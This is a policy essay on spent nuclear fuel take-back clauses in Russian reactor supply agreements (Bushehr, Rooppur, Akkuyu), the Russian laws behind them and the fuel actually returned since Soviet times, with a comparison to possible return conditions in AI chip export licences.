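# Spent fuel take-back clauses in nuclear supply contracts, and whether AI chip export licences should copy them

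## Spent fuel, supply contracts and the timing of a return promise

Spent fuel take-back is the return of used nuclear reactor fuel to the country that supplied it. The Soviet Union made it a normal part of its reactor exports, supplying fresh fuel to the plants it had designed in Eastern Europe and agreeing to take back the used fuel. Russia has continued the practice in its agreements for the Bushehr plant in Iran and the Rooppur plant in Bangladesh. Supplier and buyer agree on the return years before the plant has any spent fuel to send back.

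A government could in principle treat AI chips the same way. AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built to train or run AI models, and the United States requires an export licence to send the more capable ones to certain countries. An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item abroad, and the government can attach conditions, such as limits on who may use the item. Officials decide on the facts at the time of export, but the chips keep working for years. The approved buyer may sell them to someone the officials would have refused, or relations with the buyer's country may worsen. An operator can also partly make up for older, weaker chips by running more of them. A government with these worries might want the chips back once they have served their licensed purpose. It could write the return into the licence at the start, or wait and offer to buy the chips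 when the time comes.

Most owners of spent fuel want to get rid of it, but owners of AI chips want to keep them while they still work. In a study of shared fuel services published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the intergovernmental body that inspects civil nuclear plants, an expert group described plant owners' first priority as off-loading spent fuel early, before their storage ponds fill up (IAEA, 2005). The group listed France, India, Japan, Pakistan and Switzerland as partial exceptions, because countries short of domestic energy may see the material as a reserve.

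### How a reactor uses fuel

Fuel enters a power reactor as assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods filled with uranium pellets. An assembly in an American reactor is 12 to 14 feet long and about 10 inches square, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Spent Fuel Damage*. The uranium atoms split inside the reactor, and the heat makes steam for the turbines. Over time an assembly becomes less able to keep the reaction going, and the operator replaces it.

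American nuclear plants shut down every 18 to 24 months to replace a quarter to a third of their fuel assemblies. If they replace a third each time, an assembly stays in the reactor for three cycles, or four and a half to six years. That agrees with the figure of about five years in *Science 101*, a primer from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The fresh fuel for each refuelling is called reload fuel. A fuel contract for one reactor therefore covers a long series of deliveries, each of which later becomes a separate batch of spent fuel.

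Spent fuel cannot leave the reactor site at first because its fission products keep decaying after the chain reaction stops, giving off heat and radiation. The heat falls quickly initially and then slowly, and some remains many years after shutdown, according to the NRC's *Spent Fuel Storage in Pools and Dry Casks*. Workers move the assemblies under water into a steel-lined concrete pool beside the reactor, where about twenty feet of water above the fuel cools it and shields the staff (NRC, *Backgrounder on Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*). After several years, an operator can transfer the fuel to dry casks, which are sealed steel cylinders inside a thick outer shell, cooled by air without pumps or fans. Some countries require at least five years in the pool first, as Macfarlane (2017) notes in *Risks of Densely Packed Spent Fuel Pools*.

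Russian plants keep all used fuel on site for at least three years before transporting it, according to *Russia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a survey by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. High burn-up fuel, which has produced more energy per tonne, has to stay longer.

On these figures, fuel spends about five years in the reactor and three in the pool, so it can be shipped back about eight years after loading at the earliest. If the parties sign a return promise when the fuel is delivered, they must wait at least that long to carry it out, and longer still if they sign before the plant is built. By then the governments on both sides may have changed, and the reactor will have taken in several more reloads, each with its own return date.

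The American experience gives some idea of what happens when spent fuel has nowhere to go. The designers of American plants expected the fuel to sit in pools for a few years and then leave for recycling. According to the NRC, that route never opened and the pools began to fill, so in the early 1980s operators started looking for ways to store more fuel on site. Plant owners must still set money aside to look after the fuel until the federal government takes it for disposal, and the NRC expects the cumulative cost to keep rising.

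### A costly waste that contains plutonium

Spent fuel is expensive to dispose of, and the expense falls hardest on countries with few reactors. The usual plan is a repository, a permanent store deep underground. The IAEA group reproduced an estimate by Posiva, the Finnish waste company, that comes down to a simple formula, in millions of euros:

Cost = 450 + 0.24 × tonnes of spent fuel

The €450 million covers research, design and construction, which a country must pay for however little fuel it has. By this formula, burying 1,000 tonnes costs €0.69 million a tonne, while burying 8,000 tonnes costs €0.30 million a tonne. Finland expected about 2,500 tonnes, which would cost a little over €1 billion. The group thought these numbers somewhat optimistic. Real costs in Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had run much higher after technical difficulties, political disputes and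 decades of delay. A country with one or two reactors therefore has a clear reason to prefer a supplier who will take the fuel away.

The other reason for concern is plutonium. While the fuel is in the reactor, some of its uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb. According to Energy Encyclopedia, spent fuel from a light-water reactor, the most common type, is typically about 96% uranium, 1% plutonium and 3% fission products and other radioactive elements. One tonne therefore contains roughly ten kilograms of plutonium.

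According to *Reactor Grade and Weapons Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*, plutonium from power reactors can be used in nuclear weapons, as can every other grade with the one realistic exception of nearly pure plutonium-238, which gives off too much heat. A weapons designer would still prefer weapons-grade material, which is about 93% plutonium-239, the form best suited to bombs. Producing it requires taking the fuel out of the reactor after a short time. Power reactors leave the fuel in for much longer, so other forms of plutonium build up and the share of plutonium-239 drops below 80%.

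Spent fuel is so radioactive that nobody can handle it without heavy shielding, and extracting the plutonium inside takes a chemical plant. This radiation weakens with time. In the early 2000s, the non-proliferation researcher Cristina Chuen described in *Russian Spent Nuclear Fuel* a commercial plan by Minatom, the Russian atomic energy ministry, to store foreign fuel for 40 to 60 years before processing it, because most of the hazardous radioactivity decays over about 50 years. The same decay would make the plutonium easier to extract for a government that had kept the fuel and wanted a weapon.

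Safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to try to detect diversion of nuclear material, have no natural end date for spent fuel. Specialists advising the agency concluded that inspectors should keep watching it even after burial in a sealed repository. Removing the fuel from the country relieves inspectors there of that task, which is why outside governments care about, for instance, how much plutonium has built up in the fuel at Bushehr.

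### Reprocessing and high-level waste

Reprocessing chemically separates spent fuel into uranium, plutonium and waste. After the fuel has cooled, machines cut off the ends of each assembly and chop the rods into pieces, and nitric acid dissolves the fuel inside them. A solvent then separates the uranium and plutonium from the fission products, and a further stage separates the uranium from the plutonium. Once separated, the plutonium no longer has the fission products' radiation to protect it from theft.

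Both metals can go back into reactors, the plutonium usually as mixed-oxide fuel, a blend with uranium. Russia, China, France, India and Japan all have policies of reprocessing, according to the World Nuclear Association's *How is used nuclear fuel managed?*. But plants have separated plutonium faster than reactors have used it. According to the IAEA group, the world's power reactors produced about 89 tonnes of plutonium a year in spent fuel in the early 2000s. Reprocessing plants separated about 19 tonnes a year, but manufacturers turned only about 13 tonnes a year into mixed-oxide fuel, so about six tonnes a year went into storage. Mixed-oxide fuel also cost more than fresh uranium fuel at the time, and Chuen noted that American industry had found reprocessing uneconomical.

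The remaining liquid contains the fission products and becomes high-level waste, the most radioactive residue of reprocessing. Plants vitrify it, or melt it into glass, and each tonne of spent fuel leaves roughly 100 to 150 kilograms of this glass. The trade association lists an 80% cut in the volume for final disposal among the benefits of reprocessing. The rest still needs permanent storage, and Russia, which reprocesses as a matter of policy, does not yet have a repository for high-level waste.

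The benefit to the buyer of sending spent fuel abroad therefore depends on where the waste ends up. France has reprocessed fuel from the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland, Japan and Germany. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Case Studies of International Fuel-Conditioning and Fuel-Leasing Arrangements* explains that the customer owns the material throughout and that the agreement sets a date by which the waste must be returned. A Dutch or Belgian utility gains time and a smaller volume, but it still needs somewhere to put the vitrified waste. A small nuclear country gets much more from a supplier who keeps the waste as well, though Russian law and practice have not always matched on this point.

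### Return clause, buyback and lease

Three arrangements can bring an item back to its supplier. Suppose a car dealer wants a particular car back after four years. He can write the return into the contract of sale, so that the customer owns the car for four years and then must hand it over, and the dealer must accept it. He can instead sell the car in the ordinary way and offer to buy it back four years later, in which case the customer is free to refuse. Or he can rent the car out and own it throughout.

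A return clause is a term in the contract of sale, agreed before or at delivery, that obliges the buyer to send the item back and the supplier to accept it. With spent fuel, the buyer is paying for the supplier's obligation to accept the return. That obligation is easy to overlook with a car, because most dealers would be glad to have it back.

A buyback is a payment offered after delivery to get an item back, when neither side had a prior obligation. The owner can refuse or hold out for more, but may also never receive an offer.

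Under a lease, the supplier keeps ownership and the customer pays for use. With a hosted service, the supplier also keeps possession. For AI chips, this would mean buying computing time on machines that stay in the supplier's data centre.

Writers on nuclear fuel do not always distinguish a lease from a sale with a return clause. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes Russia as leasing fuel to its customers and taking it back after use. The IAEA group wrote that under Soviet practice spent fuel was "returning to Soviet ownership", which implies that the customer had owned it and that the arrangement was a sale with a return clause. The difference matters legally because a seller, unlike a lessor, no longer owns the fuel and has only the buyer's promise to return it. The group mentioned inspection before departure, the border crossing and arrival at the repository as possible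 points for ownership to transfer back, and said the parties might delay the transfer for decades if they regarded the fuel as a resource.

The group also thought a government should commit itself when it grants the export licence. In its model of leasing with take-back, a government that licenses its fuel company to ship fresh fuel to a foreign reactor announces at the same time what will happen to that fuel after use. Without such a plan, the lease does not go ahead. The group saw a weak point on the supplier's side, since voters there may well object to receiving spent fuel from reactors that never made electricity for them. It thought the whole arrangement moot unless the supplier could give an "ironclad guarantee" of removal.

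## What the return agreements and Russian law say

The *Agreement on Cooperation in the Construction of a Nuclear Power Plant in Iran*, which Russia and Iran concluded in August 1992 and which became the basis for Bushehr, does not mention spent fuel. It covers a turnkey plant with two VVER reactors, the Soviet and Russian pressurised-water design. Under Article 5, Russian organisations supply finished fuel assemblies for as long as the plant operates.

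Article 9 of the treaty bars Iran from reprocessing the nuclear material it receives, exporting it, or passing it out of Iranian jurisdiction, unless the two governments agree otherwise. This keeps the material away from third countries, but it also meant that Iran had no duty to send spent fuel back and, on paper, needed Russia's agreement to do so. Ten years later, Digges (2002), writing for the environmental group Bellona, reported that leaked Minatom documents still showed no legally binding agreement for the fuel's return.

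### The sentence added for Bushehr

The governments closed the gap with a protocol that entered into force on 27 February 2005 and added one sentence to Article 5. An English version is in FAOLEX, the legal database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Under the added sentence, Iranian organisations "shall transfer" the plant's spent fuel to Russia after a period of storage at the plant, and Russian organisations "shall accept" it "for provisional technological storage with subsequent recycling". Recycling presumably means reprocessing.

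This is a full return clause, with a duty on each side. The governments agreed on it well before the plant started up in 2011. It covers all the plant's spent fuel, and it has no expiry date because the 1992 agreement stays in force until both sides have met their obligations. But the sentence sets no deadline, quantity, price or penalty, so any such terms would have to be in another document.

The sentence's only timing requirement is that the fuel first spend a period in the plant's own storage, and it doesn't state how long. Russian plants keep used fuel for at least three years before moving it, but an Iranian operator who kept it for thirty would not obviously be violating this requirement. Another document may set a firmer date. The Media Line's *Iran, Russia sign nuclear fuel contract* quotes Muhammad Saidi, a senior official at Iran's atomic energy organisation, as announcing that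 one of the documents from the same signing had "set a date for return of spent fuel".

The price of the return also has to be set elsewhere. Article 6 of the 1992 agreement leaves the terms to contracts between the two countries' organisations and requires the Iranian side to pay in convertible currency for Russian goods, work and services. Accepting spent fuel looks like a service, so Iran would probably pay for it. *Rosatom Head to Discuss Nuclear Cooperation in Iran* noted at the time that the original agreement included no such payment because it included no return. (Rosatom is the state body that took over Minatom's work.) The fuel supply contract of February 2005 ran for only ten years, whereas the treaty covers the whole life of the plant, so the parties would have to renegotiate the commercial terms several times while the duty to return the fuel continued.

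Article 13 provides that the two governments consult and try to reach a settlement if there is a breach. It does not mention a court, an arbitrator or a fixed sum in damages. Article 10 covers wars, hostile acts and other causes beyond either side's control, and it also says the governments must consult at once and agree on ways to limit the damage. Neither article gives Russia a way to fetch the fuel if Iran refuses to hand it over, or Iran a way to make Russia collect it.

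The treaty also requires Iran to transfer the fuel in accordance with Iranian law and Russia to accept it in accordance with Russian law. Under international law, a state normally cannot cite its own statutes to excuse breaking a treaty, but this treaty makes performance subject to them. A new statute in either country could delay the fuel's return, and that country's government could argue that it had not broken the treaty.

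It is also unclear which reactors the 2005 sentence covers. It refers to "the nuclear power plant", which in the 1992 agreement meant two units with room for up to four. Interfax's *Moscow, Tehran sign protocol to intergovernmental agreement on eight nuclear power blocks* (2014) reported that the two countries signed a further protocol in November 2014 for eight more reactors in Iran. They planned some of these for other sites. FAOLEX's summary of that protocol mentions lifetime fuel supply but not the return of spent fuel. Judging by TASS's *Returning spent nuclear fuel to Russia from Iran envisaged in agreements*, Rosatom regards the matter as settled, but the duty TASS describes comes from the supplements to the 1992 agreement.

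### Rooppur and Akkuyu

Bangladesh has a separate treaty with Russia on spent fuel. According to Bangladesh's science ministry, the two countries' construction agreement of November 2011 already mentioned returning the fuel. They signed the full return agreement in Moscow on 30 August 2017, almost three months after the Bangladeshi cabinet approved the draft. Prothom Alo's *Dhaka, Moscow ink deal on return of nuclear waste* quotes the ministry's top civil servant, who called it a framework for returning the fuel to Russia for "temporary technological storage", then reprocessing, and then "management of the product of its reprocessing".

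The Iranian sentence has no equivalent of that last phrase, which matters because the products of reprocessing include high-level waste. A natural reading is that Russia manages the waste as well as the fuel. But managing waste doesn't necessarily mean keeping it permanently, so a cautious buyer would want written confirmation of where it will end up.

Rosatom said in a statement, quoted in The Independent's *Moscow-Dhaka reach deal on nuclear waste issue* (2017), that the reprocessing would take place at its subsidiaries and that commercial contracts would come later. World Nuclear News' *Fuel supply contract for Bangladeshi plant* reports that Bangladesh must buy its fuel from TVEL, Rosatom's fuel company, for the life of the plant, and that the two signed the supply contract in late 2018. Bangladesh therefore had the return agreement before it signed the fuel contract, although it had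 already committed to the reactors.

Russia's agreement with Turkey for the Akkuyu plant is much weaker on return. In January 2010, the *Joint Statement of the Vice Prime Minister of the Russian Federation* (2010) and the Turkish energy minister listed "removal of spent nuclear fuel of Russian origin" among the areas where the two countries would cooperate. The agreement the governments signed that May only allows for the possibility. *Turkey's Nuclear Power Plans and Nuclear Fuel Cycle Options* (Bilezikçi Pekar, 2014) quotes Article 12.2, under which such fuel "may be reprocessed in the Russian Federation" if the parties reach a separate agreement, which neither has to do. Turkey does not have to buy Russian fuel either, though its energy ministry expected to.

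This may be partly because the buyer at Akkuyu is itself Russian. Russian companies were to start with all the shares in the project company, which builds, owns and runs the plant. The company is responsible for decommissioning and waste, and pays 0.15 US cents per kilowatt-hour into each of two funds, one for spent fuel and waste and one for decommissioning. If the four 1,200-megawatt units ran at 90% of capacity, the waste fund would take in about $57 million a year, or roughly $630 for each kilogram of spent fuel. The Akkuyu agreement therefore has the most exact financial terms, although its promise of return is the weakest. In the Turkish parliament's *Foreign Affairs Committee Report* (2010), two opposition members, Şükrü Elekdağ and Onur Öymen, complained that the agreement left the disposal of the waste unclear, including what would happen to it after the plant was dismantled.

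The table compares the three arrangements. The Rooppur column follows the descriptions that officials and Rosatom gave at the signing.

| | Bushehr (1992, amended 2005) | Rooppur (2017) | Akkuyu (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Iranian organisations must transfer, Russian ones must accept | Return to Russia under a framework agreement | None |
| Trigger | End of a storage period at the plant, of no stated length | None given | A separate agreement, if the parties want one |
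| Deadline | None in the sentence; an Iranian official spoke of a date in another document | None given | None |
| Owner of the fuel | Not stated; Iran pays for deliveries, which suggests a sale | Not stated | Presumably the project company |
| Who pays | Probably Iran, on terms in the contracts | For commercial contracts to settle | The project company, through a levy on electricity |
| Where the reprocessing waste ends up | Not stated | Apparently under Russian management | Not stated |
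| Remedy for breach | Consultation between the governments | None given | No duty to breach |
| Left to a later contract | Price, schedule, transport | Price and other commercial terms | The return itself |

Leaving out the quantity does little harm, because it can be calculated from the reactor. A 1,200-megawatt VVER on a yearly cycle discharges 42 assemblies a year, each holding 534 kilograms of fuel, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Russia to take back Bangladesh used fuel*. That is about 22.4 tonnes a year per reactor, or 45 tonnes for Rooppur's two units and 90 for Akkuyu's four. Akkuyu's environmental report also gives 90 tonnes. Over sixty years, Rooppur would produce about 2,700 tonnes.

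The missing deadline is more serious. Without one, neither side can easily show that the other is late, whether the delay is one year or twenty. The lack of any remedy beyond consultation makes this worse, since the governments would have consulted anyway. A chip licence on the Bushehr model would give the exporter a right to the chips without setting a date for the owner to hand them over.

### Russian law before 2001

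Russian organisations can honour a return clause only if Russian law lets them import the fuel, and in 1992 the law allowed very few imports. Article 50 of the environmental protection law of December 1991 banned the import of radioactive waste and materials for storage or burial. Import for reprocessing remained legal, but Decree 773 of July 1995 required Minatom to send the waste from reprocessing back to the country of origin within thirty days. Chuen describes a single exemption, for contracts that predated the 1991 law and covered plants the Soviet Union had helped to build, in countries such as Ukraine, Bulgaria, Slovakia and Finland. Most of those contracts expired in the mid-1990s.

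The agreement with Iran came eight months after the 1991 law, so the exemption did not cover it. If the two governments had agreed on a return in the late 1990s, Russia could have taken the fuel only for reprocessing, and would then have had to ship the waste to Iran. Even this was doubtful in practice, because Russia's only working reprocessing plant, Mayak in the Urals, could not process fuel from the VVER-1000, the reactor model at Bushehr. That fuel went to Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, where builders had stopped work on a second reprocessing plant in 1989 with only the storage pool complete. Sending fuel from a new foreign customer there would have looked very much like the import for storage that Article 50 prohibited.

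The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts cited by Bilezikçi Pekar, considered the rule on waste the most likely reason few foreign utilities wanted Russia to reprocess their fuel.

President Putin signed three laws on 10 July 2001 that changed this. The first amended the law on atomic energy, and the second set up clean-up programmes for contaminated regions in anticipation of income from spent fuel. The third amended Article 50 to separate spent fuel from radioactive waste, so the ban on importing waste no longer covered spent fuel. Companies could now import it for "temporary technological storage" or reprocessing, and the government could decide in each case whether the reprocessing waste had to be sent back. Minatom defended the distinction by arguing that spent fuel is a valuable source of energy, and noted that an international convention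 on spent fuel and waste, which Russia had signed in 1999, makes the same distinction.

The wording of the return agreements closely follows this law. Both the Iranian sentence of 2005 and the official account of the Bangladeshi agreement refer to "technological storage" followed by reprocessing. The drafters probably chose the phrase because it names the category under which Russian law admits foreign spent fuel.

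### The dispute over the 2001 package

Minatom wanted to sell storage and reprocessing to the whole world, and did not present the package mainly as a service to buyers of Russian reactors. By 1999 it had approached the nuclear industries of Switzerland, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. A financial assessment behind the laws put the income at more than $20 billion between 2000 and 2010. Supporters proposed spending $7 billion of it on the environment, $7 billion on new storage and reprocessing technology and $2.5 billion on renovating nuclear enterprises, and giving $3.5 billion to the federal budget.

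Minatom also argued that the income would pay for dealing with Russia's own spent fuel, about 15,000 tonnes at the time, and that reprocessed fuel would be needed once natural uranium ran short, which it expected within a century. It said that concentrating storage and reprocessing in one country would reduce the risk of proliferation. In 1999 the atomic energy minister, Yevgeny Adamov, had offered to do the work under international control. Yevgeniy Velikhov, president of the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre, argued that customers in China, India and Pakistan would be more likely to order Russian reactors if Russia took back the spent fuel.

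The argument about reactor sales has held up best, given what Bangladesh later asked for. The non-proliferation argument is sound for a plant like Bushehr but much less persuasive for Swiss or Japanese fuel. Opponents also pointed out that reprocessing separates plutonium, which would be harder to track if traded commercially.

The storage figures supported the opponents. *Russia Agrees to Take the World's Nuclear Waste* puts the plan at about 22,000 tons over ten years, or some 2,200 tons a year, in return for $20 to $21 billion. That is more than $900 a kilogram, about 50% more than Akkuyu's waste fund would collect. In *Current Status of Government Regulation of Activities Associated with the Import of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Dmitriev 2005), an official of Gosatomnadzor, the Russian nuclear safety inspectorate, gave the existing capacity. Mayak had recently been reprocessing no more than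 150 tonnes a year, against a design capacity of 400. The Zheleznogorsk pool could hold 6,000 tonnes and was 57% full, which left room for about 2,600. At the planned rate, imports would have filled it in little more than a year.

Minatom intended to demand full payment in advance and use it to build new storage, so the plan depended on foreign utilities paying before the facilities existed. Dmitriev also warned that foreign fuel in the Zheleznogorsk pool would take space that Russian plants needed, and that those plants might have to shut down if their own ponds filled up.

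The inspectorate's chairman, Yuriy Vishnevskiy, publicly criticised the ministry's analysis. He thought that the ministry had misjudged the transport problems, that the transport containers fell short of international standards, and that Mayak was unsuitable for storing imported fuel. Environmentalists also cited the poor state of the railways and an earlier rail accident with spent fuel from Bulgaria. Sergey Mitrokhin, a member of parliament for the liberal Yabloko party, called for an investigation of Minatom's feasibility study, which he thought understated the costs and wildly overstated the returns. His party colleague Grigoriy Yavlinskiy predicted that thieves would get the money and Russia would be left with the waste.

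His second prediction had some basis in the law. Under the 2001 package, as Chuen explains, the foreign owner keeps title to the reprocessing waste and has the right to take it home. But the owner may well choose not to, and nothing in the law explicitly prohibited indefinite storage in Russia. Adamov himself had said in October 1999 that the waste should stay. The prospect of the waste staying in Russia was the worst feature of the plan for its opponents, but it is what makes a return agreement worth having for a country like Bangladesh.

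Polls showed that most Russians opposed the imports, and about 200 organisations tried to force a referendum, which required two million signatures. By Chuen's figures, they submitted 2,561,000 in October 2000 and the courts found 800,000 invalid, many for technicalities such as "incorrect" abbreviations of street names. *Russia Agrees to Take the World's Nuclear Waste* reports that Greenpeace collected 2.49 million and the electoral commission accepted 1,873,216, about 127,000 too few. On either count, the petition would have reached the threshold without the rejections. The organisers had aimed for 2.5 million because they thought nobody could plausibly reject enough signatures to erase so large a margin. Parliament's upper house never debated the bill, because its chairman signed it and sent it straight to the president.

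The commercial plan then failed. The United States had supplied about 80% of the spent fuel that was not of Russian origin, which gave it a say over that fuel, and it withheld consent because of concerns about plutonium and Russia's work in Iran. In July 2006 Rosatom's head, Sergei Kiriyenko, announced that Russia would not import foreign fuel, but would keep taking back fuel of Russian origin and would offer to lease such fuel for a plant's whole life. As of 2014 Rosatom had signed no import contract with a new customer, according to Bilezikçi Pekar. The lasting effect of the 2001 package has been to give take-back a legal basis.

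### What the law requires

A new environmental protection law of January 2002 kept the changes. Bilezikçi Pekar wrote in 2014 that Russia could accept foreign spent fuel only under an international treaty and a commercial contract based on it, and only after an environmental assessment of the whole transfer. This helps explain why the treaties contain so little detail. Russian law requires them as the legal basis for the contracts, and the parties can leave the working terms to the contracts.

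Since 1995, Russia's default has shifted from returning reprocessing waste to keeping it. Under Decree 773, the waste had to go back to the country that sent the spent fuel unless an old contract applied. Under government guidelines of July 2003, waste from Russian-made fuel can as a rule stay in Russia, while waste from foreign-made fuel should go back to the owner. A law of June 2011 banned the import and export of radioactive waste in general. It exempted spent fuel from its provisions and allowed the export of waste from reprocessed foreign fuel only where an international agreement provides for it.

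The Iranian sentence does not provide for returning the waste, so under the 2011 rule the waste from Bushehr's fuel would remain in Russia. The same would be true of Akkuyu if Turkey and Russia ever made their separate agreement and left the waste out of it. But Russian legislators can change that rule, and they rewrote the rules on spent fuel or its waste several times between 1991 and 2011. A buyer who cares about the waste would do better to have the treaty cover it.

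In 2014 Russia had no plant that could reprocess fuel from the VVER-1200, the reactor model at both Rooppur and Akkuyu, although it was building one at Zheleznogorsk. Until a suitable plant is operating, fuel returned for temporary storage and later reprocessing can only be stored.

Several authorities have to approve a shipment even when a treaty and a contract are in place. In the early 2000s, according to Dmitriev, both the reprocessing enterprise and the foreign client needed permits from the inspectorate, and the client also needed an import licence from the economics ministry. Minatom set the quantity after considering environmental conditions around the receiving plant. It had to coordinate its decision with regional and local governments, so a region that did not want the fuel could object years after Moscow had promised abroad to take it. At the Russian border, the Zheleznogorsk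 enterprise took over the risk of loss and the job of guarding the fuel. Before a train left, inspectors checked the casks, their certificates, and that every country on the route had signed an agreement on guarding the fuel, so a transit country could stop a return without being a party to the return clause.

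## Fuel actually shipped back to Russia since Soviet times

Buyers of Soviet power reactors have sent more than 5,000 tonnes of spent fuel back to Russia, about two thirds of it from Ukraine. The Soviet Union collected fuel from its allies free of charge until the late 1980s. Most of these returns then stopped within a few years, and the countries that resumed them had to pay.

### The Soviet terms

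The Soviet Union wanted the spent fuel for the uranium it contained. Its planners expected a uranium shortage, according to Bellona (2003), and in the mid-1960s they decided to build a reprocessing plant, RT-1, at Mayak. The plant started work in 1976 on fuel from submarines, icebreakers and VVER power reactors. The recovered uranium could go into new fuel for the RBMK, the graphite-moderated type of reactor used at Chernobyl.

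Soviet officials assumed that the plutonium and uranium in a batch of fuel were worth as much as the reprocessing cost, and therefore charged nothing. Kudrik (1998), writing for Bellona, calls this the "zero-value" principle. It comes down to a simple sum:

Charge to the buyer = cost of reprocessing − value of the recovered uranium and plutonium

The Republic of Bulgaria's *Eighth National Report on Fulfilment of the Obligations Under the Joint Convention* (2024) states that returning spent fuel under the original contract cost Bulgaria nothing, and that the contract made no provision for sending the high-level waste back to Bulgaria.

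These terms were very good for the buyer, but they depended on a Soviet estimate of what the metals were worth. By late 1993 Mayak had 26 tonnes of plutonium in store, according to Nuclear Monitor's *Finnish shipment condemned* (1993), which suggests that Russia had little use for it. The uranium shortage had not arrived either, and Minatom was still forecasting one when it argued for the 2001 laws. If the metals are worth less than the reprocessing costs, somebody has to pay the difference, and by Kudrik's account Mayak asked its customers to do so from 1991.

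### What each buyer sent back

*Difficult Legacy* (Cochran, Bowling and Powers, 1996) surveys the spent fuel of nine countries for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. It is the fullest account of the early returns, but gives no tonnage for Czechoslovakia or Armenia. Other records count assemblies instead of tonnes, so the table's estimates assume 120 kilograms of heavy metal (uranium and plutonium) per VVER-440 assembly. That figure comes from a Slovak store that holds 600 tonnes, or 5,000 assemblies, according to the survey.

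| Buyer | Sent back | When | Why returns stopped | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 2,448 assemblies, of which 1,944 from Greifswald come to about 230 tonnes (estimate) | Until the end of the 1980s | Transport through Poland stopped; all reactors closed in 1990 | Start date; weight of the 504 assemblies from Rheinsberg |
| Czechoslovakia | Fuel from the Bohunice plant | Until 1989 | The agreement ended | Any quantity |
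| Hungary | 273 tonnes, plus 3.4 tonnes of damaged fuel in 2014 | 1989 to 1998 | War in Yugoslavia; new store at the plant | Whether the 273 tonnes include the 1998 shipment |
| Bulgaria, first period | About 3,086 assemblies, or 370 tonnes (estimate) | 1977 or 1979 to 1988 | End of the free terms | Start date disputed |
| Bulgaria, second period | About 5,400 assemblies | 1998 to 2021 | War in Ukraine | Full tonnage |
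| Finland | 280 tonnes before 1995, then one shipment in 1995 and one due in 1996 | 1981 to 1996 | Finnish law | Weight of the last two shipments |
| Ukraine | 3,360 tonnes since 1993 | Before 1992, and from 1993 | Contracts due to end in 2018 | Quantity before 1992; date of the last shipment |
| Armenia | No figure | No date | Reactors shut from 1989 to 1995 | Everything |

East Germany sent back about a third of its spent fuel. *157 * 10⁶ MWh (Electric) with 6217 Fuel Elements* (Böhme, Griep and Schweitzer, 2000) reports that the transports through Poland stopped at the end of the 1980s and that the ponds then filled up. At reunification in 1990, the Greifswald and Rheinsberg sites held 5,283 spent assemblies and 934 fresh ones. Germany shut the reactors, and the company in charge chose to keep the fuel in sealed dry casks for up to 40 years. It also sold some of the fuel. *Storage of spent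 fuel from the nuclear power plants Greifswald and Rheinsberg* reports that lightly used assemblies from the newest Greifswald unit went to the Paks plant in Hungary.

Czechoslovakia had two VVER-440 plants but sent fuel to the Soviet Union from only one, Bohunice, in the Slovak part. Fuel from Dukovany, in the Czech part, was moved to Bohunice to replace fuel that had gone to Mayak. When the country split, the Slovak government wanted the Czech fuel out, and the two governments agreed to return it to Dukovany by 1997. In December 1992 the Czechs decided against reprocessing on economic grounds. Two years later they signed a framework agreement with Russia that would have allowed it if all the by-products were returned to the Czech Republic. In 1998 Kudrik listed both countries among those still shipping to Mayak, but the American survey found no Slovak contract in force and only a framework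 agreement for the Czechs.

Hungary returned spent fuel under a 1966 nuclear cooperation agreement, although its first power reactor did not start until 1982. Stimson Center's *Spent Nuclear Fuel in Hungary* puts the total at 273 tonnes, or between four and five years of spent fuel from the Paks plant. After the Soviet collapse, Hungary signed a new contract in August 1994 that let Russia bury the reprocessing waste at Mayak, although Russian law prohibited this. Cochran and colleagues put the first load, in January 1995, at about 110 tonnes and the price at $10 million a shipment. That is about $90 a kilogram, a seventh of what Bulgaria paid in 1998. However, the 110 tonnes may cover several trains, since the first Bulgarian train of 1998 carried about 29 tonnes. At 29 tonnes a shipment, the price would be about $345 a kilogram.

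The Hungarian authorities would have preferred to keep sending the fuel back, but they built a dry store at Paks in case Russia stopped accepting it. About 30 more tonnes went to Mayak after a Russian government decree of October 1998. Bellona reports that the war in Yugoslavia then halted the trains. The last Hungarian power-reactor fuel to go back was 30 assemblies wrecked in a cleaning accident in 2003. They reached Russia in August 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *Damaged Paks fuel sent to Russia* (2014).

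Finland was the only Western buyer. Its utility Imatran Voima ran two VVER-440s at Loviisa and returned their spent fuel "under separate contracts" with the Soviet supplier (Koskivirta and Hägg, 1986, *Transport of Spent Fuel from Loviisa Nuclear Power Plant to the USSR*). The Soviet side provided the casks and railway wagons, and the Finns provided road trailers to reach the station. The parties renegotiated the contract every five years, and Russia took it over when the Soviet Union dissolved. Finland did not have to take back any waste.

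Finland chose to end its shipments of spent fuel to Russia. A law from the 1970s required the export of all nuclear waste, but a 1994 law banned it, with a temporary exception for Loviisa. According to The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Export Halted*, parliament voted unanimously to end the exports from 1997. Members objected on ethical and environmental grounds and were unsure what Mayak was doing with the material.

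East German, Czechoslovak and Bulgarian returns all stopped in 1988 or 1989, at least a year before Mayak began to charge and two years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The price change therefore can't have caused the first interruption, although it made it harder to resume shipments. Finland's shipments continued throughout. Its five-yearly contracts may have helped, because the Finnish buyer and Russian supplier already had a routine for agreeing new terms. Russia may also have valued Finland more as a paying customer. The Moscow Times describes the Finns as paying for the service, in a practice dating from Soviet times.

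### Bulgaria pays to start again

Bulgaria sent 21 shipments to the Soviet Union from its Kozloduy plant in the first period, and then none for ten years. Kudrik says Bulgaria suspended its shipments because Mayak began to demand money in 1991. In an earlier article, Kudrik (1998) put the last shipment seven years before September 1998, which would fit this explanation. But the Bulgarian government dates the last return on the original terms to 1988, as does Peev's *Spent fuel generated by the Kozloduy nuclear power plant*, which gives the total as 3,086 assemblies. The agreement expired in 1990. It is more likely that shipments had already lapsed when the charges began, and that Bulgaria did not want to pay for a service it had been getting for nothing.

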